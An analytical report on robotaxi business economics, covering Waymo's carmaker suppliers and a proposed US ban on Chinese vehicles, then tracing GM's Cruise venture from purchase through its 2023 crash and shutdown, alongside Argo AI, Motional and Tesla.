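If Hyundai really charges about $50,000, it is not using the tariff to raise its price, which is close to what it would be if Waymo had a cheap alternative. Hyundai may care more about volume than price, or Waymo may have persuaded it that another carmaker with an American factory could supply the cars. The $50,000 may also be a guess based on the car's showroom price.

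A ban would remove the Ojai from the comparison. Rules already restrict Chinese software and hardware that link a car to the outside world or help it drive itself. According to Electrek, the Zeekr vans arrive without Chinese connectivity hardware and sensors, and Waymo installs its own. Waymo argues that it complies because Zeekr supplies only a basic vehicle.

The Connected Vehicle Security Act would end that argument by covering the vehicle itself. In early December 2026, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) announced that members of both parties and both chambers had agreed on the bill. It would apply to vehicles "designed or made" in China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026). Vimal's *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*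 (2026) reports that it would prohibit imports, production, sales and resales, among other things, beginning in January 2027, so Zeekr could not get around it by opening an American plant. The rules on hardware would start in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026).

The bill is not yet law. *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*, by Stumpf, reports that the House was due to vote in the week after the announcement, under an expedited procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The bill would then need approval from the Senate and the president, who has invited Chinese carmakers to build in America. The ban would last at least 15 years, and the Commerce Department could extend it five years at a time. A Waymo spokesperson told Axios that the company supports the broader aims of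 the bill's authors and intends to comply.

Waymo's stock of 5,000 imported vans, which is larger than its whole fleet in November, would reduce the effect of the ban if the law let it keep using them. But Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. Even with all the vans and its 3,500 or so Jaguars still running, it would need about 11,500 more. Most would have to come from Hyundai, because Toyota will only be starting tests in Japan that year. If the ban let Hyundai charge $62,000 per car instead of $50,000, 11,500 cars would cost Waymo an extra $138 million. Hyundai could charge more only if it had not already agreed a price for those cars, which it may have done in the 2024 partnership, since that covers several years.

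Zeekr has far fewer alternatives. Axios suggests that Waymo could send future vans to robotaxi markets outside the United States, but in Japan and the United Kingdom they would compete with Toyota's cars. A van made for one customer is also hard to sell to anyone else.

### The European cap

Popa writes that only one approval route for fully automated cars is valid across the European Union, and it allows 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Individual countries can approve more, but only for their own roads. Waymo plans to start in Munich in late 2027 under German rules.

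The cap of 1,500 cars a year makes Europe a poor market for a large factory. Hyundai told investors in August that its Waymo cars would support expansion abroad as early as 2027, according to WardsAuto. At $50,000 each, 1,500 cars would bring in $75 million a year, which is very little for a company that planned to sell 4.16 million vehicles in 2026.

The cap can be valuable, however, to a carmaker with an approved vehicle. Suppose Waymo wants 4,000 robotaxis a year across the EU and has three approved types, which allow it 4,500. If one supplier leaves, Waymo can buy only 3,000. Losing the other 1,000 costs it $105 million, at the earlier surplus of $105,000 each. Without the cap, it could replace the supplier's 1,500 cars with a rival model that cost $8,000 more each, and would lose only $12 million. The supplier's added value is almost nine times as large with the cap.

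A fourth approved type would remove most of that value, since Waymo could then lose any one supplier and still buy 4,500 cars. An operator therefore has good reason to get more types approved than it needs. The carmaker's best hope is a second operator that wants the same type, because the two operators would then compete for the same 1,500 cars, as in Case 3.

### Uber as a second kind of buyer

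Uber also needs cars, but it invests in the companies that make them. According to WardsAuto, Uber invested $300 million in Lucid as part of a plan for up to 20,000 Gravity SUVs with Nuro's system. In March 2026 Uber said it would invest up to $1.25 billion in Rivian through 2031 and planned to add up to 50,000 Rivian R2 SUVs as robotaxis.

Uber's investments come to $15,000 for each planned Lucid and up to $25,000 for each Rivian. They give Uber a stake in the companies, and it still has to pay for the cars. Chrysler's experience suggests that money already received protects Lucid better than an order for "up to" some number of cars. The money can help pay for engineering before the first car is sold, which reduces the risk of hold-up. In exchange, the carmaker gives up part of its future profit, and Uber's stake gains value if the carmaker does well from robotaxis.

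A second buyer helps carmakers most when it can use the same car. If Waymo cut its order after Hyundai had paid for tools to build redundant steering and braking, Hyundai could still use them for other customers. Popa reports that Hyundai sees interest from beyond Waymo. According to AutoTechInsight's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors*, Uber is deploying 500 Ioniq 5s in 2026, with sensors fitted by the engineering company Roush, to collect driving data for partners that include Waymo and WeRide. These cars are not robotaxis, but they show that several companies can work with the same model.

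Having two robotaxi companies as customers is more likely to raise a carmaker's sales volume than its prices. Two separate services need more cars than one shared app, as in Lian and van Ryzin's model. But the two companies bid against each other only if the carmaker cannot supply both, and 50,000 cars over two or three years is a small number for a large carmaker. Uber and Waymo also each buy from several suppliers, and Uber may need fewer robotaxis than Waymo in the same city because it can use human drivers at peak times.

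### If Waymo sold its system instead

All these deals depend on Waymo's decision to run its own service. The University of Virginia's Darden School of Business uses Waymo as a teaching case on this choice. Waymo could keep expanding its ride service, or it could concentrate on the driving system and supply it to carmakers. Supplying carmakers would probably need less capital and bring in less revenue, but might have a higher profit margin. Darden also discusses self-driving trucks, which Waymo tested in Texas before scaling the work back in 2023 to concentrate on rides.

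The account for one car shows why Waymo might find it attractive to supply its system to partners. Over five years, a robotaxi takes $657,000 in fares and leaves $206,000 for research and profit, a margin of 31% before research. Waymo first has to spend $90,000 on the car and its hardware. Suppose a partner bought and ran the car instead and kept $40,000 of the $206,000. If everything else stayed the same, Waymo could charge $166,000 for the use of its system. Its revenue would fall by three quarters, but almost all of the remaining revenue would be left for research and profit. Waymo would also avoid having to raise $1.44 billion to add 16,000 cars.

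Waymo would give up $40,000 a car and, more importantly, its direct relationship with riders. The partner would also have to accept $40,000, and one that had many riders or could use another driving system would ask for more.

Waymo now pays carmakers for vehicles, but carmakers would pay Waymo if they put its system in cars for private buyers. The price would depend on how many good driving systems were available. Selling cars with the system could still be worth much more to Toyota than the robotaxi order, since Toyota sells millions of cars a year and could charge customers for the feature. Toyota seems to be trying both, and the robotaxi work gives its engineers practice at fitting Waymo's hardware on a normal production line.

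### Interchangeable or scarce

Waymo's record mostly supports the view that carmakers are interchangeable. Its service kept growing as it moved from Chrysler to Jaguar to Zeekr, and it is now adding Hyundai and Toyota. Axios reports that Waymo designed the latest version of its driving system to move between vehicles, and most of the installation takes place in its own plant. None of these carmakers is known to receive a share of the fares, and the only reported price for a Hyundai is what an ordinary sale might bring.

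The tariff is the strongest evidence that suitable cars are scarce, because Waymo would hardly have paid about $40,000 extra per van if an equally good American-built car had been ready. Preparing a car also takes years. The Ojai carried its first public riders more than four years after Waymo and Zeekr announced their partnership. Hyundai needed two years to begin regular deliveries of a car it was already selling, and Toyota will need about two years from its first agreement to begin tests in Japan. Waymo can replace any of its carmakers over five years but may not be able to do so within one.

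Some carmakers also need the work. Since the American tax credit for electric cars ended, several have written down the value of their electric-car factories, whereas Muñoz said that Hyundai had decided to "make the most out of our assets". An idle factory weakens a carmaker's bargaining position. Suppose $7,000 of the $45,000 cost of the car in Case 1 is for a plant that Hyundai has to pay for anyway, and Hyundai has no other buyer for the car. Any price above $38,000 is then better than leaving the line idle, and the equal-split price falls from $49,500 to $45,500. At that price, Hyundai would earn only $500 on the car after paying for the plant.

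The Georgia plant does not look idle, however. Hyundai has adjusted it to build more hybrids and fewer electric cars, according to Popa. In May 2026 it was preparing to add a second shift and a second production line (Hansen, 2026, *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai's Georgia plant, but they can't do everything*). If hybrids can fill the line, Hyundai does not have to accept a low price from Waymo. In that case, the robotaxi order is useful mainly because it gives Hyundai a buyer for its electric-car technology when fewer private customers want it.

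Selling vehicles to robotaxi companies is still ordinary business for carmakers. They earn a modest profit on each car, sell more cars and perhaps collect some engineering fees. A carmaker with a suitable vehicle, such as Hyundai, could ask for a higher price when an operator is suddenly short of cars, as Waymo might be in 2027 if Congress bans the Ojai. By 2028 or 2029, Toyota or another carmaker could be ready to supply the American market, which would shrink Hyundai's advantage again.

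## What happened between GM and Cruise, 2016 to 2025

GM bought Cruise in 2016 and tried to own the driving system and run the robotaxi service as well as build the vehicles. It stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending about $10 billion. Hyundai and Toyota sell cars to Waymo, which provides the driving system. GM's position was very different from theirs, so Cruise is weak evidence that carmakers cannot profit from robotaxis.

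### From 40 employees to a $30 billion valuation

Kyle Vogt and Dan Kan founded Cruise in San Francisco in 2013. Their first product was a $10,000 kit that would let some Audis steer and brake for themselves on highways. They dropped it before release and turned to software that could drive a car through a city with no one at the wheel. GM announced in March 2016 that it was buying the company, which then had about 40 employees.

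GM paid $581 million for Cruise, according to Michigan Public (2024). Some reports in 2016 gave a price of more than $1 billion, and the difference may be the GM shares that Cruise's staff received with the deal. Some of those shares depended on technical and commercial milestones, according to General Motors' annual report for 2022. GM left Cruise in charge of its own technology and business plans, hoping to avoid the problems that often arise when a large company buys a small one. Cruise had 1,500 employees by mid-2019, according to General Motors (2019), and about 3,800 in 2023.

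GM persuaded other companies to share the cost of Cruise. In 2018 SoftBank's Vision Fund, a large Japanese technology fund, agreed to invest $2.25 billion. It paid $900 million first and would owe the remaining $1.35 billion only once Cruise's cars ran without drivers (Fortune, 2022). This limited what SoftBank could lose if Cruise's technology failed. Honda invested $750 million the same year, promised about $2 billion more over 12 years, and later planned to bring Cruise's vehicles to Japan.

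Cruise raised a further $1.15 billion in May 2019 at a valuation of $19 billion. In 2021 it raised $2.7 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion, with $1 billion coming from GM and the rest from Microsoft, Walmart and others. Microsoft became Cruise's preferred supplier of cloud computing, and Walmart used Cruise's cars to deliver groceries.

Cruise's 2021 investors received preferred shares that would convert to ordinary shares if the company went public. They had an equal claim to any dividends but could not make Cruise buy the shares back. In a merger, sale or closure, they would receive either the shares' value as recorded in the accounts or their proportional share of the proceeds, whichever was larger. These terms protected them well if Cruise was sold at a low price, but much less if it ran out of money.

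By the end of 2021, outside investors had put roughly $3.8 billion into Cruise, about as much as its operating losses from 2018 to 2021. GM had also invested heavily, but it was still sharing the risk with them.

SoftBank's second payment, of $1.35 billion, came due once Cruise started driverless rides. In March 2022, GM instead bought SoftBank's shares for $2.1 billion and invested the $1.35 billion itself, which raised its stake to about 80%. Fortune reported that Cruise confirmed this settled the debate over a stock market listing. Owning more than 80% also let GM include Cruise in its federal tax return, where Cruise's losses could reduce the tax on profits from trucks. At the 21% federal rate, a loss the size of Cruise's in 2023 would save GM up to $570 million.

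Cruise's staff had no market for their shares because the company was not listed, so Cruise dropped the condition that tied the shares to a listing. GM then began offering to buy them every quarter. The change cost GM $1.1 billion in 2022, and GM excluded that amount from Cruise's reported operating loss.

### The Origin and the $50 billion forecast

Cruise's robotaxis were modified Chevrolet Bolts, small electric cars made by GM. In January 2020 Cruise unveiled a replacement, the Origin, an electric shuttle with no steering wheel or pedals. GM would build it in Detroit. Cruise expected it to cost about $50,000 each to mass-produce and to last a million miles. In June 2021 GM gave Cruise a $5 billion credit line, enough for 100,000 vehicles at that price.

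A robotaxi that lasts a million miles could save an operator about $20 a day, which is worth one extra ride. In the earlier account for one car, a $50,000 vehicle drives 270,000 miles in five years, which costs about $27 a day. Over a million miles, the same price comes to about $7 a day. At that pace, though, the vehicle would have to stay in service for more than 18 years, and its electronics would be out of date long before then.

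American safety standards assume that a car has controls for a driver, so the Origin needed an exemption. GM and Cruise applied to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for one in February 2022. GM was ready to start production a year later, but by September 2023 the agency had still not decided. GM paused production that November, and in June 2024 Cruise put off the Origin indefinitely and planned to use the next version of the Bolt instead.

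General Motors took $631 million in charges, mostly write-offs, for abandoning the Origin, according to its annual report for 2024 (*Form 10-K*). If each Origin saved $20 a day, a fleet of 17,000 would have needed about five years to save that much. A custom vehicle therefore makes sense only for an operator that expects a very large fleet.

On an earnings call published by MarketBeat, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, spoke of Cruise making $50 billion in annual revenue by the end of the decade. The call dates from early 2022, since Barra was celebrating Cruise's opening to the public and still expected SoftBank to pay its $1.35 billion. Cruise repeated the forecast in spring 2023, along with a goal of $1 billion a year by 2025.

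A robotaxi that gives 18 rides a day, as Waymo's do, takes in about $131,000 a year at the assumed $20 fare. Revenue of $50 billion would require about 380,000 cars, nearly 100 times Waymo's fleet in November 2026. The goal for 2025 would have required about 7,600 cars. In September 2022 Cruise had around 100 robotaxis in San Francisco and was talking about 5,000. Its reported revenue that year was $102 million, but GM reclassified most of this as interest and other non-operating income, so fares cannot have been more than a small part of the total.

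GM sold 4 million vehicles to dealers and other customers in 2024, so it could have built the forecast's 380,000 robotaxis in about five weeks if it had switched all its factories to them. The forecast's harder requirements were a driving system that worked in many cities and regulators who would allow it.

### The losses

The figures below come from GM's annual reports. They begin in 2017, the first full year in which GM owned Cruise.

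| Year | Operating loss ($ million) | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 613 | Tests in San Francisco, Arizona and the Detroit area |
| 2018 | 728 | SoftBank and Honda invest |
| 2019 | 1,004 | Valuation reaches $19 billion |
| 2020 | 887 | Cruise presents the Origin and starts tests without a driver |
| 2021 | 1,196 | Microsoft and Walmart invest |
| 2022 | 1,890 | GM buys out SoftBank; paid driverless rides begin |
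| 2023 | 2,695 | Crash in San Francisco; Cruise stops its service |
| 2024 | 1,701 | Cruise shelves the Origin; GM ends robotaxi funding |
| Total | 10,714 | |

GM's measure of Cruise's losses leaves out unusual charges. GM's breakdown by division for 2022 to 2024 lists $1,057 million for the staff shares in 2022, $478 million for cutbacks in 2023, and $1,107 million for the Origin and the closure in 2024. Including these charges brings the total loss to about $13.4 billion.

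More than half of Cruise's operating losses came after GM bought out SoftBank. In 2023 Cruise's loss equaled 18% of what the rest of GM earned. In the third quarter of 2026, the loss at Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, was about 5% of the rest of Alphabet's operating profit.

### The crash and the lost permits

In June 2022, Cruise received the first permit from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge for driverless rides, ahead of Waymo. San Francisco's city government complained in January 2023 that driverless cars stopped unexpectedly in traffic and drove into emergency scenes. On August 10, 2023, the commission nevertheless voted 3–1 to let both Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at any hour throughout the city.

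On October 2 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at 7 miles an hour. She was seriously injured.

Cruise's staff met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. According to the department, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention the dragging. The officials learned of it from another government agency. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a safety driver, and Cruise soon stopped running all its cars nationwide. In November it recalled 950 of them for a software update, and Vogt resigned as chief executive.

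GM then became much more involved in Cruise and made its general counsel, Craig Glidden, one of Cruise's two presidents. A law firm that investigated for Cruise concluded in January 2024 that Cruise's poor leadership was largely to blame for the suspension.

Cruise's three penalties totaled $2.1 million, about what it lost every seven hours in 2023. The California commission fined it $112,500 in July 2024, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September and required extra reports for at least two years. In November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to a federal agency, and paid $500,000. The prosecutors agreed not to pursue the case if Cruise met their conditions for three years.

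The lost time cost much more. Cruise put cars back on public roads in May 2024 but never reopened its driverless service, and still had an operating loss of $1.7 billion that year.

### The end of the robotaxi business

On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. It said that expanding the business would take considerable time and money, and that the market was becoming more competitive. Barra added on a call with analysts that running a robotaxi fleet was expensive and "not our core business".

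GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, said the company had spent a year reviewing its strategy and had talked to potential investors. S&P Global reported that none of the options seemed to serve GM's business and shareholders, because a robotaxi service would need much more time, and much more capital than the $10 billion GM had already invested. Jacobson's wording suggests that GM had some alternatives but disliked the terms, which it has not published.

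GM raised its stake in Cruise from about 90% to 100% in less than two months. On February 4, 2025, it announced that Cruise's board had approved a merger offer and that GM now owned all of Cruise, according to General Motors' *GM acquires full ownership of Cruise*. Cruise told its riders the same day that the service would not return, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Cruise not relaunching robotaxi service following full GM acquisition*.

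*Cruise Jobs Lost as General Motors Takes Complete Control* (Hope, 2025) reported that about half of Cruise's remaining staff lost their jobs. AutoGuide's *GM Wants To Bring Super Cruise Self-Driving Technology To Urban Roads* puts the cut at roughly 1,000 people, which would leave about 1,000, compared with 3,800 in 2023.

The decision added $0.5 billion in charges to GM's fourth quarter, according to General Motors' *GM releases full-year and fourth-quarter 2024 results and 2025 guidance* (2025). GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year after the restructuring. Cruise's operating loss in 2024 was $1.7 billion, so GM apparently meant to keep spending several hundred million dollars a year on self-driving technology. It planned to use the technology in privately owned cars, starting with Super Cruise, its hands-off driver assistance system.

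### The crash and Waymo's lead

The October 2023 crash best explains the timing. Until then Cruise was opening in new cities, and its losses had grown every year since 2020. Afterwards it had no driverless service or chief executive, and it faced three government investigations.

Cruise had settled all three investigations by the time GM gave up at the end of 2024, so GM probably did not see the crash as the main problem. The crash probably did more harm by using up a year and about $2.8 billion, including special charges, while Cruise earned almost nothing from riders and Waymo kept growing.

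Waymo's lead was a real reason for GM to stop, and GM was presumably referring largely to Waymo when it mentioned a competitive market. Waymo was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week in October 2024. But the two companies had the same permission to operate in San Francisco in August 2023, so much of the lead GM faced in December 2024 was a result of the crash.

It is harder to judge how far ahead Waymo was before the crash. The city's complaints about Cruise and the recall of 80 Cruise cars in August 2022, after an earlier crash, suggest that Cruise's driving system was less mature. If Cruise expanded before the system was ready, the crash was partly a result of being behind. Barra's public forecast of $50 billion a year must have added to the pressure to expand.

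### Whether GM could afford it

GM had the money to continue. In November 2023, the month after Cruise lost its permits, GM's board approved a $10 billion share buyback, and in June 2024 it approved another $6 billion. The first buyback alone was almost six times Cruise's 2024 operating loss.

GM's promises about how it would use its money limited what it could spend on Cruise. It aims for an average return of at least 20% on the capital it invests, then keeps about $18 billion in cash and returns the rest to shareholders. It also planned to spend $10 billion to $11 billion in 2025 on factories, new models and battery ventures. A robotaxi service that might start to earn money in the 2030s had to compete for funding with trucks that were already earning money.

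GM's shareholders had invested in a carmaker, not a technology company, and a carmaker has to survive years of poor car sales. Alphabet can absorb larger losses. It made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in one quarter of 2026, whereas GM's adjusted operating profit for all of 2024 was $14.9 billion. Lack of money is therefore a weak explanation. A strong one is a carmaker's reluctance to accept large losses for many years, which Iyer and Alton had pointed to in 2019.

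### Too much control, or too little

GM could have done harm by controlling Cruise too much or too little. Until the crash, it arguably controlled Cruise too little. Cruise decided for itself how fast to expand and how to deal with regulators, and the law firm's investigation found serious failures of leadership. GM sent in its general counsel only after the damage was done. Its long experience with recalls and safety regulators could have been one of the most useful things it had to offer.

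GM may have had too much control over Cruise's finances. Buying out SoftBank ended the plan for a stock market listing, which would have let Cruise raise money from investors interested in robotaxis and given its staff a market for their shares. Instead Cruise depended on GM for nearly all its money, so when GM lost patience, there was nobody else to fund it.

Waymo's continued growth is a reason not to make too much of this, since Waymo is also unlisted and has a much larger parent company. However, Waymo has raised money from outside investors alongside Alphabet, including in its $16 billion round of February 2026, while Cruise's last large round with outsiders was in 2021. GM might have found investors easily in 2022, when Cruise had its first driverless permits, but by 2024, when GM was looking for them, Cruise had no service.

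### What the case says about carmakers and operators

GM owned most of Cruise, so a weak bargaining position with the operator cannot explain what happened there. The argument that operators will keep most of the profit depends partly on carmakers having that weak position. If Cruise had paid GM an extra $1,000 for each Origin when GM owned 80% of Cruise, GM would have gained $1,000 as a carmaker and lost $800 as an owner. The remaining $200 would have come from Cruise's other shareholders.

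The case is better evidence of what it costs a carmaker to own the scarce part of the business. In 2024 GM's North American division earned about $4,200 on each vehicle it sold. At that rate, Cruise's losses of $13.4 billion equaled the profit on 3.2 million vehicles, nearly a year of the division's sales. To earn more than an ordinary margin on robotaxis, a carmaker has to risk the profit on a very large number of other vehicles.

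GM gained little from being a carmaker. The Bolt was an ordinary car, and Waymo managed well with other companies' vehicles. The Origin, which only a company with a factory could have supplied, never entered service. In Teece's terms, GM's factories were a complementary asset that Cruise's rivals could easily replace, so owning them did not make up for a weaker driving system.

Like the Fisher brothers, Cruise's engineers could leave. Between 2022 and 2024 GM paid about $1.1 billion in cash for Cruise employees' shares, partly to keep staff while Cruise had no stock market listing.

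The record of who sold shares, and when, shows who did make money from Cruise.

| Seller | When | What GM paid |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and early investors | 2016 | $581 million |
| SoftBank | March 2022 | $2.1 billion |
| Cruise staff | 2022 to 2024 | About $1.1 billion |
| Remaining preferred shareholders who sold | December 2024 | An "insignificant amount" |

The first three groups received about $3.8 billion, more than a third of the $10 billion that GM says it invested. That money increased GM's share of Cruise but did not improve the cars. SoftBank received $909 million more than the recorded value of its shares in GM's accounts. The preferred shareholders who sold in December 2024 gave up shares recorded at about $1.2 billion in the accounts.

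Those shareholders had a right to at least the accounting value in a merger or sale, but that right was worth only as much as Cruise could pay. Cruise had no income from riders, was losing well over $1 billion a year, and had a majority owner that refused to fund robotaxis any longer. Without a deal, the other shareholders could expect almost nothing, which helps explain why they accepted so little. Some may also have had other business with GM that mattered more to them.

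Some people did make large sums from the scarce asset, mainly those who sold while investors still believed in it. GM did badly in these deals until the very end, when the shares had lost nearly all their value.

### Was GM right to stop?

After the announcement, Vogt, Cruise's former chief executive, wrote on X that "GM are a bunch of dummies". He knew the technology better than almost anyone, but he was also running Cruise when the crash happened, and he did not say in the post what GM should have done.

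A fuller case against GM would start with its timing, because it closed the service a month after Cruise settled with prosecutors, when much of the damage was behind Cruise. Less than four years before the closure, investors had valued Cruise at $30 billion, and fourteen months after it they valued Waymo at $126 billion. GM gave up its chance at a share of the robotaxi market to save a little over $1 billion a year, while spending far more on buying back its own stock.

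Whether GM should have continued depends on what the next few billion dollars would have bought, not on what it had already spent. Suppose Cruise needed $2 billion a year for five more years. On that $10 billion, GM's 20% target would require a profit of $2 billion a year. A Waymo car in the earlier account has about $41,000 a year left after its own costs, so Cruise would have needed about 49,000 such cars before paying for any further research. If GM thought it had a one in three chance of success, it would have needed three times the profit if it succeeded, or about 146,000 cars. If competition also cut the fare to $15, each car would have only $8,400 a year left, and Cruise would have needed more than 700,000 cars at the same odds.

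A calculation based on what investors might pay is more favorable to Cruise. If Cruise could have become worth a quarter as much as Waymo was in February 2026, GM's 90% stake would have been worth about $28 billion. A one-in-three chance of that is worth a little over $9 billion, slightly less than the extra $10 billion. The decision therefore depends heavily on Cruise's chance of catching up, and GM had the best information about that. GM had also spent a year talking to potential investors without getting a deal it wanted.

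Stopping in December 2024 seems reasonable on this evidence, though a company with more patient shareholders might have continued. GM's decision to buy out SoftBank in March 2022 is harder to defend. SoftBank was due to invest $1.35 billion in Cruise and share its later losses. GM instead paid SoftBank $2.1 billion for its shares and invested the $1.35 billion itself, shortly before Cruise's losses peaked. If GM had waited until December 2024, it could presumably have bought the same shares for almost nothing.

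## How carmakers try to own self-driving revenue themselves

Ford and Volkswagen gave up on a venture similar to Cruise two years before GM did. Hyundai kept funding its own developer after its partner stopped. Tesla builds the cars, the driving system and the app, while GM now hopes to sell self-driving to the people who buy its trucks. All of them want more than the margin on a car, but they differ in how much they must spend before they know whether the driving system works, and in how much of the revenue they could keep if it does.

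### Ford, Volkswagen and Argo AI

Argo AI was a start-up in Pittsburgh whose founders had worked on self-driving at Google and Uber. In 2017 Ford promised it $1 billion over five years and took a majority stake. In a deal announced in 2019, Volkswagen contributed $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving unit, which the companies valued at $1.6 billion. Volkswagen also agreed to buy $500 million of Ford's Argo shares. The deal gave the two carmakers equal stakes in Argo, which was valued at more than $7 billion.

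Ford and Volkswagen shared the cost of Argo, but this meant the project needed both of them to keep funding it. In October 2022 Ford decided to stop. Argo had failed to attract new investors, and Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, thought profitable driverless cars were a long way off and that Ford might not need to develop the technology itself. Volkswagen did not want to continue alone, so Argo closed, and some of its engineers moved to the two carmakers.

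Ford's $2.7 billion charge on Argo probably exaggerates what it lost in cash. In 2020, when Volkswagen's investment put a price on Argo, Ford recorded a $3.5 billion gain on its stake, and much of the later charge cancelled that paper profit. Ford's $1 billion commitment is a better guide to its cash cost. Volkswagen's purchase of shares was due to return half of that, though the owners may have paid in more later. Either way, Ford spent far less than the $10 billion that GM put into Cruise, partly because Argo closed before it had a large commercial service to pay for.

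### Hyundai and Motional

Hyundai and the car-parts maker Aptiv started Motional in 2020 as an equally owned joint venture valued at $4 billion. Aptiv contributed its self-driving business and engineers, and Hyundai contributed $1.6 billion in cash and about $400 million in engineering services and other resources.

Aptiv stopped funding Motional in 2024. Motional paused its commercial service and cut about 40% of its staff, according to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026). Hyundai then put in another $475 million and paid Aptiv $448 million for 11% of the company. That price valued Motional at about $4.1 billion, roughly the same as at the start, even though it could hardly have survived without Hyundai's money. GM had likewise paid SoftBank when it left Cruise early, but Cruise's last outside shareholders, who were in a similar position to Aptiv, received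 almost nothing. Hyundai may have paid more to get control quickly, or to stay on good terms with a supplier.

Hyundai had committed about $2.9 billion by then, and it now has a working service through Motional. In March 2026 Motional's cars returned to Las Vegas on Uber's app with a person in the driver's seat, and on December 2 Motional removed that person. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that the cars serve the Strip, downtown and a shopping area, but not yet the airport. The fleet will start small, and neither Hyundai nor Uber has published its size. By March, Motional had provided more than 130,000 public rides (Major, 2026, *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas*), which is about as many as Waymo provides in two days.

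Hyundai now has a car and a driving system, but it relies on Uber to reach riders. Motional (2022) described a ten-year agreement with Uber that could reach millions of riders. Someone who orders an UberX may get a Motional car at no extra cost and can switch to a human driver. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, joined the same app in Las Vegas in November, so Uber can now fill an order there with either company's car or with a human driver. Motional therefore adds little value to any one ride.

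By the earlier estimates, a robotaxi like Waymo's earns $360 a day in fares, which leaves an operator with its own app $113 for research and profit. If Motional earned the same fares through Uber and Uber took 25%, Uber would collect $90 and would presumably pay the $27 for payment fees and customer support. That would leave Motional $50 and Uber $63.

Even so, $50 a day comes to about $91,000 over five years, at least 25 times what Hyundai would earn from selling a $50,000 car at its usual margin. Hyundai would need about 16,000 cars earning that much to make 10% a year on its $2.9 billion, before paying for any further research. Hyundai is partly hedged because it also supplies the same car model to Waymo.

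### Tesla

After GM left, Tesla was the only American carmaker still pursuing robotaxis, according to *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024). Tesla's service began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys, each with a supervisor on board. The Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying riders there in September 2026. It has since started in Dallas, and Tesla says it will reach Miami on December 10.

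Tesla publishes few figures about its robotaxi service, and outsiders count different things. The Texas register lists vehicles that a company may run without a driver, though a listed car may not be carrying passengers yet. IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) reported that the register included 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos on November 17. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) found that riders had logged fewer than half of the registered Cybercabs. The other figures below come from Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* and 苏's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (2026), an account of Tesla's third-quarter results.

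| Measure | Figure | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercabs registered in Texas, late November | 1,107 | State register |
| Cybercabs that riders have logged | 518 | Riders |
| Robotaxis in service in all cities, early December | More than 1,300 | Robotaxi Tracker, from riders and public data |
| Driverless miles to the end of September | Nearly 2 million | Tesla |
| "Autonomous" miles to December 2 | 10 million | Tesla, which did not say whether supervised miles count |

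Waymo's cars drive 10 million miles in less than three weeks. Tesla is growing fast from a small base but has fallen far short of its own forecasts. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said its robotaxi service would be available to half the American population by the end of 2025. By July 2026 it had reached only a handful of cities, and The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* found the company more guarded.

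Tesla is clearly not limited by how many cars it can build. Its Texas factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, so the 1,107 on the register are about three days' output at full capacity. Tesla also plans a plant in Berlin that could build up to a million a year from 2029. A carmaker that owns its driving system can build a fleet quickly, but it may still have to wait until the system is good enough to put the fleet to use.

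Tesla's approach also carries regulatory risk. GM and Cruise never received the exemption they sought for the Origin, whereas Tesla self-certified that the Cybercab meets federal standards. The safety regulator, NHTSA, responded with 21 requests about how it did so. If NHTSA rejected the certification, Tesla might have to change or park cars it had already built. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in the first two months, but without the miles driven, the crash rate can't be calculated and compared with Waymo's.

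Tesla does not report what its robotaxis cost. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue was flat at $28.05 billion and operating profit fell by 56%. Research spending rose by 69% to $2.76 billion. If that increase of about $1.1 billion a quarter lasted a year, it would exceed Cruise's worst annual loss, but it also paid for humanoid robots and other AI work. Tesla's shareholders have tolerated this spending and approved a pay package for Musk with targets that include a million robotaxis, whereas GM's shareholders expected buybacks. But 财联社's *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026) quotes an investor asking whether a cut in this year's planned capital spending, from $25 billion to $20 billion, meant that the robotaxi and robot projects were running late.

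For now, car owners almost certainly pay Tesla much more for self-driving than riders do. If all 1,300 of Tesla's robotaxis were as busy as Waymo's and charged $20 a ride, they would take in about $170 million a year, and the real figure is probably lower. Full Self-Driving, Tesla's supervised driver-assistance system, had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September, up from the 1.48 million Tesla reported three months earlier. At $99 a month each, those 1.74 million subscriptions would bring in about $2 billion a year. That is an upper limit, because Tesla's count includes people who bought the system outright.

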